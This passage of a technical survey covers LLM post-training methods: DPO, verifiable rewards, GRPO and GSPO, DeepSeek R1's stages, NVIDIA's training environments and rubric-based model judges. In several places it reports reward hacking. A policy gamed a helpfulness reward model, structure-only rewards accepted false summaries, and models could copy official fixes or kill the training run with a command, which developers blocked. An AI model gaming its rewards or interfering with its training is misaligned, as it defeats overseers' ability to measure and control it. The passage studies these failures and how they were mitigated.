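The developers that dropped DPO have mostly not explained why. Lambert hypothesizes that DPO smooths out rough edges left by supervised training on answers very different from what the base model would write. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 had this kind of training, learning largely from answers by Qwen and DeepSeek models. A developer whose supervised examples come from its own models would have fewer rough edges to remove. Timbers is less sure that the change rests on evidence and thinks fashion may have played a part. He points out that NVIDIA kept a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback in Nemotron 3 Super and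 saw large gains from it.

The models still using DPO come from public or nonprofit institutions, which fits both accounts. Lambert, who also worked on OLMo 3, says the Allen Institute's recipe stayed at three clear stages because the institute could not scale up its organization the way companies do. He expects DPO to remain useful to teams building a recipe from scratch and needing gains at low cost. OLMo 3's pairs were also cheap to make. A larger and a smaller model from the same family each answered a prompt, and the larger model's answer counted as the better one.

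Xu and colleagues placed DPO after reinforcement learning, reversing the order used in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. They wanted DPO to improve qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, which their program-checked rewards did not cover. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used only online DPO at this stage, pairing the best and worst of 12 answers to each prompt. On the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so they first ran an offline stage on 245,898 pairs.

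They set $\beta$ to 25 in the offline stage and 0.1 in the online stage. The offline loss divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, so the two settings are equally strong for a 250-token answer. Readers can't compare values of $\beta$ between reports without knowing whether each developer divided by length.

Preference training raised the average score on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. Each online run took less than 12 hours. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers, the larger model's score rose from 25.9 to 59.4, while its average answer grew from 253 to 495 tokens. Model judges tend to favor longer answers, so the added length may explain some of the gain. The model followed instructions about as well as before.

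## Rewards computed by rules and tests

For some requests, a short program can check whether an answer is right, so a developer doesn't need a model of human preferences. DeepSeek, Alibaba and NVIDIA have each built a large reinforcement learning stage around rewards computed this way, called rule-based or verifiable rewards. Meta had already run similar checks for Llama 3, but only to choose training examples.

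### What a rule can check

Developers have written rules for several kinds of output:

- For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference. DeepSeek has the model put its answer in a box so that the program can find it.
- For code, the program compiles the answer and runs it against tests.
- Format rules check, for example, that the reasoning sits between the required markers or that the output fits a given data structure.
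- A language rule counts how many of the words are in the intended language.
- For an agent that uses tools, the program compares the database at the end of the task with the correct one.

A rule covers only the property it tests. In one set of tasks, Nemotron 3 Nano had to summarize a document in a specified structure. *Nemotron 3 Nano* explains that NVIDIA rewarded any summary with a valid structure, regardless of content, so a false summary could earn the reward. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to determine. NVIDIA later added formal proofs, which a computer can verify, to Nemotron 3 Super's training.

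The same check has different effects as a filter and as a reward. Meta trained Llama 3 to imitate solutions that passed its tests, and discarded failed solutions that it could not repair. In reinforcement learning, failed answers also affect training, because the update makes them less likely. A flawed test does more harm as a reward because the model keeps writing new answers as it changes. Each update makes the bad programs that pass the test more likely, so later batches contain more of them, whereas a flawed filter lets a limited number into the dataset.

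### How GRPO turns scores into updates

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the rewards don't change the model.

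| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard prompt therefore has a strong effect, but if the model solves a prompt only 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one. So developers who use GRPO spend much of their effort finding prompts that are neither too easy nor too hard.

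The full objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO clips this ratio in the same way, but it subtracts its KL penalty from the reward at every token. That penalty accumulates over the answer, which *DeepSeek-R1* suggests may discourage long reasoning.

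DeepSeek also doubted PPO's value model, which must predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is difficult when the model writing the answer may later revise or contradict what it has written. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one parameter at its usual setting, and nearly as well after careful tuning. DeepSeek chose GRPO mainly because it avoids this tuning and doesn't need memory for a value model.

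The choice of algorithm doesn't determine the source of the reward. Alibaba used GRPO with a learned reward model for Qwen2.5, while the Allen Institute used PPO with rule-based rewards for Tülu 3.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1-Zero

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It checked mathematics answers and competition code with rules wherever it could, because rules are harder to exploit. It used a learned reward model for everything else.

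DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero. It applied GRPO directly to V3's base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. It prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, each between markers, without advising it how to reason. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score.

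Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers per question. In 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, another benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model discovering how to reflect on its work. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The new limit may explain some of the late change.

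The run took about 101,000 processor-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, not counting the pretraining of V3. The number of questions used is unclear. DeepSeek describes the run as 1.6 passes over the data, which implies about 208,000 questions, but lists only about 80,000 reasoning prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic.

### What each stage of R1 changed

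R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and it was weak at general tasks. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and tested the model after each one. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the small cold-start set, and the second was reinforcement learning with rewards computed by rules. For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, many of them written by the second-stage model. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning with rewards from both rules and learned reward models.

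| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
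| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold-start model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the lower AIME score to the small cold-start dataset. The first reinforcement learning stage recovered 15 of those points and barely changed the IFEval score, which suggests that rule-based rewards mostly improve the skills they are based on.

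After the third stage, the newly fine-tuned base model scored higher on AIME than the model that had written its reasoning examples. Those examples included only correct answers. Code editing scores also rose sharply, which DeepSeek credits to the added software engineering data.

In the final stage, the largest percentage-point gain was 25.5 on AlpacaEval, where the learned reward models probably mattered most. DeepSeek calls the improvements in code and mathematics marginal. That description suits AIME, where the score rose by 1.7 percentage points, or about half a problem. It doesn't suit the Codeforces rating, which rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

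R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on CNMO and GPQA. R1's extra training stages therefore did little for competition mathematics, but they improved coding, instruction following and general usefulness.

### The language-consistency reward

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

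$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek added this language reward to the others without scaling it down. A correct answer with 60% of its words in the right language earns a combined 1.6 for accuracy and language, while a wrong answer entirely in that language earns 1. Correctness therefore always counts for at least as much as language.

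When all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO's normalization magnifies small differences in language consistency. If eight answers are 98% in the target language and the other eight are 100%, the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong. The group then trains the model toward consistent language, though without the language reward it would have provided no training signal.

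DeepSeek tested the reward's effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had trained on R1's data. Language consistency got steadily worse during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop because readers prefer reasoning in one language. It did not report the same test on R1 itself.

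### How other developers adopted the method

The Allen Institute named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024), two months before R1 came out. RLVR keeps the usual objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Other researchers had already done this for mathematics alone. The Allen Institute added checkable instructions and made RLVR the last stage of a general pipeline, after DPO. Scores rose on targeted tasks, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and held steady on others. R1-Zero used the same kind of reward for all of its post-training.

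In addition to using averaged reward models, Google DeepMind rewarded Gemma 3 for correct mathematics answers and for code that worked when run. It did not report how much these rewards contributed.

In May 2025, NVIDIA fine-tuned the largest Llama-Nemotron model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO on science questions to try to surpass DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA dropped questions that a smaller model solved at least 75% of the time. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each final answer matched the reference.

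Alibaba used far fewer prompts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage with only 3,995 problems, each paired with a way to check the answer. The problems had to be new to the model, as hard as possible while still within its reach, and spread across many subjects. The largest Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps of GRPO. After two more stages, the released model scored 85.7.

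This 15-point gain equals that of R1's first reinforcement learning stage, with about a twentieth as many listed reasoning prompts. But the two runs had different starting points. Alibaba's cold-start examples came from QwQ-32B, which it had already trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so Qwen3 had learned some of the results of that training by imitation. Alibaba also doesn't give its batch size or number of answers per problem, saying only that both were large, so the two runs' step counts can't be compared.

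### Why Alibaba replaced GRPO with GSPO

Two months after the Qwen3 report, Alibaba researchers reported in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that large models could collapse during training with GRPO, often irreversibly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings did not help.

Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to GRPO's probability ratio. Developers usually sample a large batch of answers and split it into several updates. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated policy, and the ratio is supposed to correct for this mismatch. GRPO computes the ratio separately for each token, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a ratio based on one sampled token adds noise without correcting the mismatch. The noise builds up over long answers.

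The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their "experts", or groups of parameters, for each token. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts used for a given answer changed after each update, so token probabilities fluctuated widely. Alibaba had worked around this with Routing Replay, which reuses the older policy's choice of experts when computing the ratio, but this required extra memory and communication between processors.

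Their replacement, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), keeps GRPO's advantage but computes one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answer and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so one erratic token has little influence and the limits are much tighter. Zheng and colleagues stopped rewarding increases in $s_i$ above 1.0004, whereas their limit for a single token in GRPO was 1.27. If every token in a good answer becomes 0.1% more likely, GRPO clips none of them, while GSPO clips the entire answer. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens in their experiments, yet it learned faster with the same compute and didn't need Routing Replay. Alibaba then used it for its latest Qwen3 models.

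*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) questions whether GSPO works because of its corrected weighting. Using the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it compares GSPO with a version that clips whole answers but does not weight them by the ratio. The two learning curves mostly overlap, which suggests that GSPO works because it clips whole answers and that the corrected weighting matters little.

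NVIDIA kept GRPO and dealt with the instability in other ways. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it froze the router, which selects the experts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes computing the model's output layer at higher precision and replaying the router's earlier choices, much like the technique Alibaba had abandoned. Together, these changes cut the mismatch between NVIDIA's training and generation software more than tenfold.

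Developers also use GRPO with widely different settings. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so an answer could become 11 times as likely before the upper limit applied. It found that lower values prevented learning from many tokens.

### NVIDIA's training environments

NVIDIA extended the method to many more kinds of tasks. It calls each combination of tasks, tools and scoring an environment. The tasks for Nemotron 3 Nano add up to about 350,000:

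| Environment | Tasks | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 135,000 | Multiple-choice answer |
| Competition mathematics | 121,000 | Final answer |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 46,000 | Program |
| Competition programming | 22,000 | Up to 50 unit tests |
| Questions on long documents | 12,000 | Language model as judge |
| Structured output | 9,000 | Required structure |
| Subtle instructions over several turns | 3,000 | Language model as judge |
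| Simulated bank customer service | About 1,000 | Final state of the database |
| Simulated office work | 690 | Final state of the database |

According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, NVIDIA trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, but for Nemotron 3 it combined all the environments in every batch. Training on one environment at a time often damaged other skills beyond recovery, while scores on all benchmarks rose steadily in the combined run.

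NVIDIA also controlled task difficulty. It removed every task that the supervised model always solved, since GRPO learns nothing from them. It then set a target pass rate for each batch and lowered it over time, so the tasks became harder. With random sampling, the model concentrated on easier tasks and failed to learn the harder ones.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports using 21 environments and 37 datasets. NVIDIA trained on real software issues in a separate stage because each attempt took so long that it would have delayed the other training. The model worked on a copy of a code repository and got a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests. The copies were on the same machine as the training software, so the model could have stopped the training run with a command that ends other processes. NVIDIA blocked such commands.

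*Nemotron 3 Ultra* explains that once training includes many environments, each domain contributes only a few examples to a batch, so the model learns less about each one. NVIDIA therefore also trained more than ten specialist models in parallel with the combined stage.

For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA ran rule-based and preference-based reinforcement learning together and added environments for olympiad programming and financial research. The programming environment has 2,847 training problems and gives no partial credit. NVIDIA trained one specialist to follow objects through video, with a continuous reward for how accurately it located them. If the specialist's reasoning was not properly marked off, NVIDIA set the answer's advantage to −5. This was harsher than any penalty for a wrong answer, because GRPO's formula cannot give an advantage below −3.87 with 16 answers.

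"Verifiable" is also used more loosely now than it was for R1-Zero. For the reasoning specialist, NVIDIA used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to judge whether mathematics and science answers were correct. Only the code rewards came from running tests. Developers can therefore report verifiable rewards whether a program or a language model checks the answers.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

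NVIDIA tested whether more supervised fine-tuning could achieve the same result as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It compared two Nano checkpoints, one trained for about three passes over the supervised examples and then with RLVR, and the other trained for about five passes over the same examples without RLVR. The first matched or beat the second in every domain tested.

A higher score doesn't prove that the model learned from correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1 and random rewards by 21.4. Rewards for wrong answers and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

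Their explanation is that the Qwen model already had a useful habit of reasoning by writing out Python code without running it. Training made this habit more common, whatever the reward. Random rewards favor no answer on average, but GRPO's clipping can still strengthen what the model already tends to do.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word more than half the time, so it had probably seen the test in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped.

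These results mostly cast doubt on studies that rely on one family of models and old benchmarks. DeepSeek took R1's mathematics training problems from competitions before 2023 and removed about six million pretraining texts that overlapped with mathematics tests. It admits that this filtering misses paraphrased problems. R1-Zero's 88.1 on CNMO 2024 is better evidence than its AIME score, because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

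### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second, so its average accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

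*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reports that, in several model families, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at a problem, but worse when both were given many attempts. The paper concludes that current training mostly raises the probability of correct reasoning that the base model could already produce.

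DeepSeek partly agrees in its account of R1. It describes base models as having substantial potential for reasoning, and says that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute can bring it out. R1-Zero had no supervised stage, but its base model, the V3 base model, had already been trained on many examples of worked reasoning. The training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

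Two 2025 papers challenged Yue and colleagues. *ProRL*, by NVIDIA researchers, argues that earlier runs were too short. After more than 2,000 training steps on varied tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that its base model failed however many attempts the researchers allowed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that the measure is flawed because a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When answers counted only if a language model also judged the reasoning correct, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model.

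A more recent result also favors the trained model. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) gives scores for an 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.4 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.3 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 73.3 |
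| HMMT, February 2025 | 9.8 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 8.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 63.3 |

On AIME 2025, the number of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts doubled from 11 to 22 after training. This number would not have risen if training had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve within 16 attempts. However, the original model would usually fail all 16 attempts on a problem it solves once in 200. Ruling out the possibility that it could already solve the additional problems at such low rates would take hundreds of attempts per problem.

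## Model judges and rubrics as sources of reward

Most requests to an assistant have no answer that a program can check. A program can count the words in a letter of complaint, but it can't determine whether the letter is persuasive. Developers first handled such requests with scalar reward models trained on preferences. Several now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of an answer and then gives it a score.

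### Reward hacking and R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek limited R1's preference-based rewards to the last 400 training steps because it had seen reward hacking in longer runs. *DeepSeek-R1* defines reward hacking as a model exploiting flaws in the reward function to score highly without doing what people intended. OpenAI had tried to limit the same problem in InstructGPT with a KL penalty.

DeepSeek's only published evidence is one training curve. As the policy trained against the helpfulness reward model, its reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek attributes this to the policy learning to write answers that the reward model scores too highly, which can weaken its complex reasoning. The reward alone would not have revealed the problem, but DeepSeek also tracked a benchmark with checkable answers. The 400-step limit seems to have worked, since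 R1's Codeforces rating rose during the final stage.

Besides the 25.5-point gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, that stage raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 75.6 to 92.3. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both, and DeepSeek-V3 had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to judge the pairs that trained the helpfulness reward model. R1 may therefore have partly learned to write answers that model judges score highly. Votes from people do suggest that the final model was good at chat. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting and is based on users' comparisons of anonymous models. But users never voted on the checkpoint from before the final stage, so we can't tell from the votes how much that stage improved R1's chat ability.

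Policies can also exploit programs that check their work. A model being trained to repair software can look up the official fix instead of working it out. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that, to prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all later changes from its copies of code repositories and blocked commands that could download them again. A developer can close such a leak once it is known, but correcting a learned reward model requires retraining it. DeepSeek gave this as one reason to avoid such models for reasoning tasks.

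### How a generative reward model produces a score

The details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt.
2. The judge receives the prompt, the answers and usually something to judge them by, such as a reference answer, a list of principles or a rubric.
3. The judge writes a critique of each answer.
4. It ends with a verdict in a fixed format, and a program reads the score from it.
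5. The developer may repeat steps 3 and 4 several times and combine the scores.
6. The score enters GRPO like any other reward.

When the judge has a reference answer, its task is close to a rule-based check. DeepSeek published the prompt it used to select some of R1's supervised examples. The judge receives a question, a reference and a candidate answer, and writes an analysis followed by "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference in reasoning and conclusion and has no errors, and an incorrect answer as one with major errors. An answer with one minor error fits neither definition, so its grade depends on the judge.

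A rubric divides the judgment into separate items. *DR Tulu* (2025), on training a model that searches for sources and writes cited reports, gives each prompt its own weighted items. The judge marks each item 0, 0.5 or 1. A weighted average turns the marks into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the mark for item $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose a user asks for a short email explaining a late refund. The rubric requires the true reason (weight 3), the new payment date (weight 2) and fewer than 120 words (weight 1).

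| Answer | True reason | New date | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Answer B wins even though it only half explains the delay. Answer A would win only if the first item had a weight above 4. The choice of weights is therefore a judgment about what matters, as a labeler's preference is, but a developer can read and change the weights.

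*DR Tulu* argues that concrete rubric items leave less room for a judge's biases and make its scores more consistent. Writing them for every query takes a lot of work, so developers can have a model do it. *MatrixReward* (2026) prints a prompt for this purpose. The model receives a query and four answers ranked by quality, and writes three to five short items with weights from 1 to 3. The prompt includes instructions to treat the ranking as guidance, to allow for other valid answers and not to reward length for its own sake. The judge can then assess one item per call or all of an answer's items in one call. For a group of 16 answers and five items, the first method takes 80 calls and the second takes 16.

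### Training a model to judge

DeepSeek had used a model judge before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 giving feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgment. V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench and 89.6 with six votes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model specifically for judging. The researchers, from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, had their judge write principles for each prompt, critique the answers against them and score each answer from 1 to 10. They trained it in two stages:

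- For supervised fine-tuning, they sampled critiques of answers whose ranking they already knew. They discarded critiques that failed to put the best answer first, and dropped prompts that the judge always got right.
- For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 if the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise.

The judge is therefore trained with a rule-based reward, even though no rule can assess the answers it judges. The known rankings come from existing preference datasets, so labelers' preferences still shape the judge's scores.

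To use more computing power per judgment, Liu and colleagues sampled up to 32 critiques, shuffling the answers each time, and added up the scores. This also makes the scale finer, since the totals for 32 critiques range from 32 to 320. They then trained a "meta" reward model, the same size as the judge, to rate the critiques, and counted only the scores from the higher-rated half.

| Judge | RewardBench | Human preferences (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | RMB | Average |
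|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Generative judge, 27B | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| The same judge, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| 32 votes, filtered by the meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

PPE and RMB are other tests of reward models. The generative judge was better on average than a scalar model built on the same base, Gemma 2 27B, but clearly worse at picking the correct answer when it could be checked. The best result also depended on a scalar model, the meta model.

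Writing principles raised the average from 67.5 to 69.9. The quality of the principles also mattered. In a preliminary test on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with its own and 77.8 with a filtered set. An untrained Gemma model scored 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0. The filtered scores are inflated, however, because the researchers kept the principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, and a developer training on new prompts would not have the right verdicts to filter with.

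Scalar reward models remain competitive on tests like these. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports average scores over four benchmarks. Qwen3-8B scored 81.8 when prompted to judge, and a reward model trained from it scored 82.0. Another trained reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 90.9, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B at 87.0. So developers who abandoned scalar models probably didn't do it to gain accuracy on fixed test pairs. Those tests don't measure how well a judge remains reliable while a policy is trained against it.

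### From V3.2's rubrics to V4's self-judging policy

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. DeepSeek used rules to score the reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, it used a generative reward model with separate rubrics for each prompt. It also used this method for some search tasks, with rubrics covering several aspects of quality, so that the model would learn to be both helpful and factually reliable.

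This stage lasted thousands of steps, compared with R1's 400 steps of preference rewards, which suggests DeepSeek found the new rewards harder to exploit. But rule-based tasks ran alongside the general ones throughout, and they may have limited the damage from any exploitation by penalizing losses in reasoning ability.

By V4, DeepSeek had dropped scalar reward models altogether. *DeepSeek-V4* describes collecting rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify and using the policy itself as the generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the same network both to write answers and to judge them. DeepSeek says that this brings the model's reasoning into the scoring, makes the scores robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. In describing the judge, DeepSeek gives no example rubric, number of annotations or comparison with a separate judge, and doesn't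 explain how it rewards good judging. It could check the verdict against a known ranking, as Liu and colleagues' rule does.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had already published a similar design. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with what Moonshot calls a self-critique rubric reward. According to the blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on open-source and in-house preference data to teach it to judge. One copy of K2 then wrote answers, and another compared them in pairs against the rubrics. A tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean lists the main criteria as clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction. The rubrics also forbid certain behaviors, such as opening with praise, which is an easy way to please a judge without improving the answer.

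Moonshot kept training K2's critic on tasks with checkable answers during reinforcement learning. This ties the critic's judgments to some outside evidence, but it helps with grading essays only if better judgment of mathematics or code carries over to them.

### Alibaba and NVIDIA use separate judges

Alibaba followed Qwen3's reasoning stage with a general stage covering more than 20 tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists three kinds of reward:

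- Rules scored tasks such as following instructions and formats.
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model, scored answers against a reference where one existed. This avoided rejecting correct answers just because their wording or format differed.
- A scalar reward model trained on human preferences scored answers that had no reference.

Alibaba therefore kept a scalar model for the open-ended requests on which DeepSeek later stopped using one.

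NVIDIA uses generative judges for chat but trains them as separate models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it is smaller or less capable. Generative judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new judge from Ultra's supervised checkpoint with more training data.

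This judge compares two answers and predicts a score for each, plus a ranking score. If the developer supplies principles, the judge applies them one at a time before giving overall scores, and only these serve as the reward. Without principles, it judges general helpfulness and quality. NVIDIA trained the chat specialist in several rounds, testing it after each one and collecting new data aimed at its weaknesses. NVIDIA could change the principles between rounds without retraining the judge.

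NVIDIA also added preference training to the specialist for instruction following and factuality, to stop it from overfitting to the narrower environments that otherwise made up most of its training. DeepSeek had the opposite concern with R1, where too much preference training damaged skills that rules could check.

### What these methods share with Constitutional AI

Using written principles to guide a model's feedback goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, which Liu and colleagues credit with introducing principles for language models as handwritten criteria for producing safe training data. Anthropic had a model criticize and revise its own answers using these principles, then choose the less harmful of two answers. Anthropic used those choices to train a scalar preference model, which supplied the reward. In the newer pipelines, the judge's score is itself the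 reward, so the developer can change the criteria without training another preference model.

Anthropic wrote general principles about harmlessness, while the newer rubrics mostly define what makes an answer helpful, often for one prompt at a time.

| System | What guides the judge | Who writes it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | General principles about harm | Anthropic's researchers | The principles |
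| Liu and colleagues' judge | Principles for each prompt | The judge | The judge model |
| *Kimi K2* | Shared rubrics and prohibitions | Moonshot | The rubrics |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Rubrics for each prompt | Not stated for general requests | A short description |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubric-guided data | Not stated | A short description |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Optional principles | Whoever runs the judge | The judge model |

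A published constitution shows which values a developer chose, but not how consistently the model applied them. When a developer publishes a judge, outsiders can test how it scores any answer, though they can't tell which principles the developer gave it during training. Anyone can also download V4 and ask it to judge answers. But the released model was distilled from many specialists, so it isn't the judge that scored the specialists' answers during training.

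### The case for and against self-judging

Having a model judge its own outputs saves labor. It also avoids the problem Meta had with Llama 2, whose reward models needed new human comparisons to keep up with the chat model. The judge is never weaker than the policy it scores, and NVIDIA found that weaker judges were the most open to exploitation.

The claim that a better reasoner makes a better judge has less support. Liu and colleagues tested R1 as a judge on 300 RewardBench comparisons, and it did worse than an older, smaller DeepSeek model that had gone through only the supervised stage of their judge training. Long reasoning did not replace training in how to judge, though V4's policy does get such training.

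One common objection is self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own answers too highly. This matters when a judge compares answers from different models. It matters less in GRPO, where every answer in a group comes from the same policy. If the judge adds the same bonus $c$ to each reward, the bonus cancels:

$$(r_i + c) - \text{mean}(r_1 + c, \dots, r_G + c) = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

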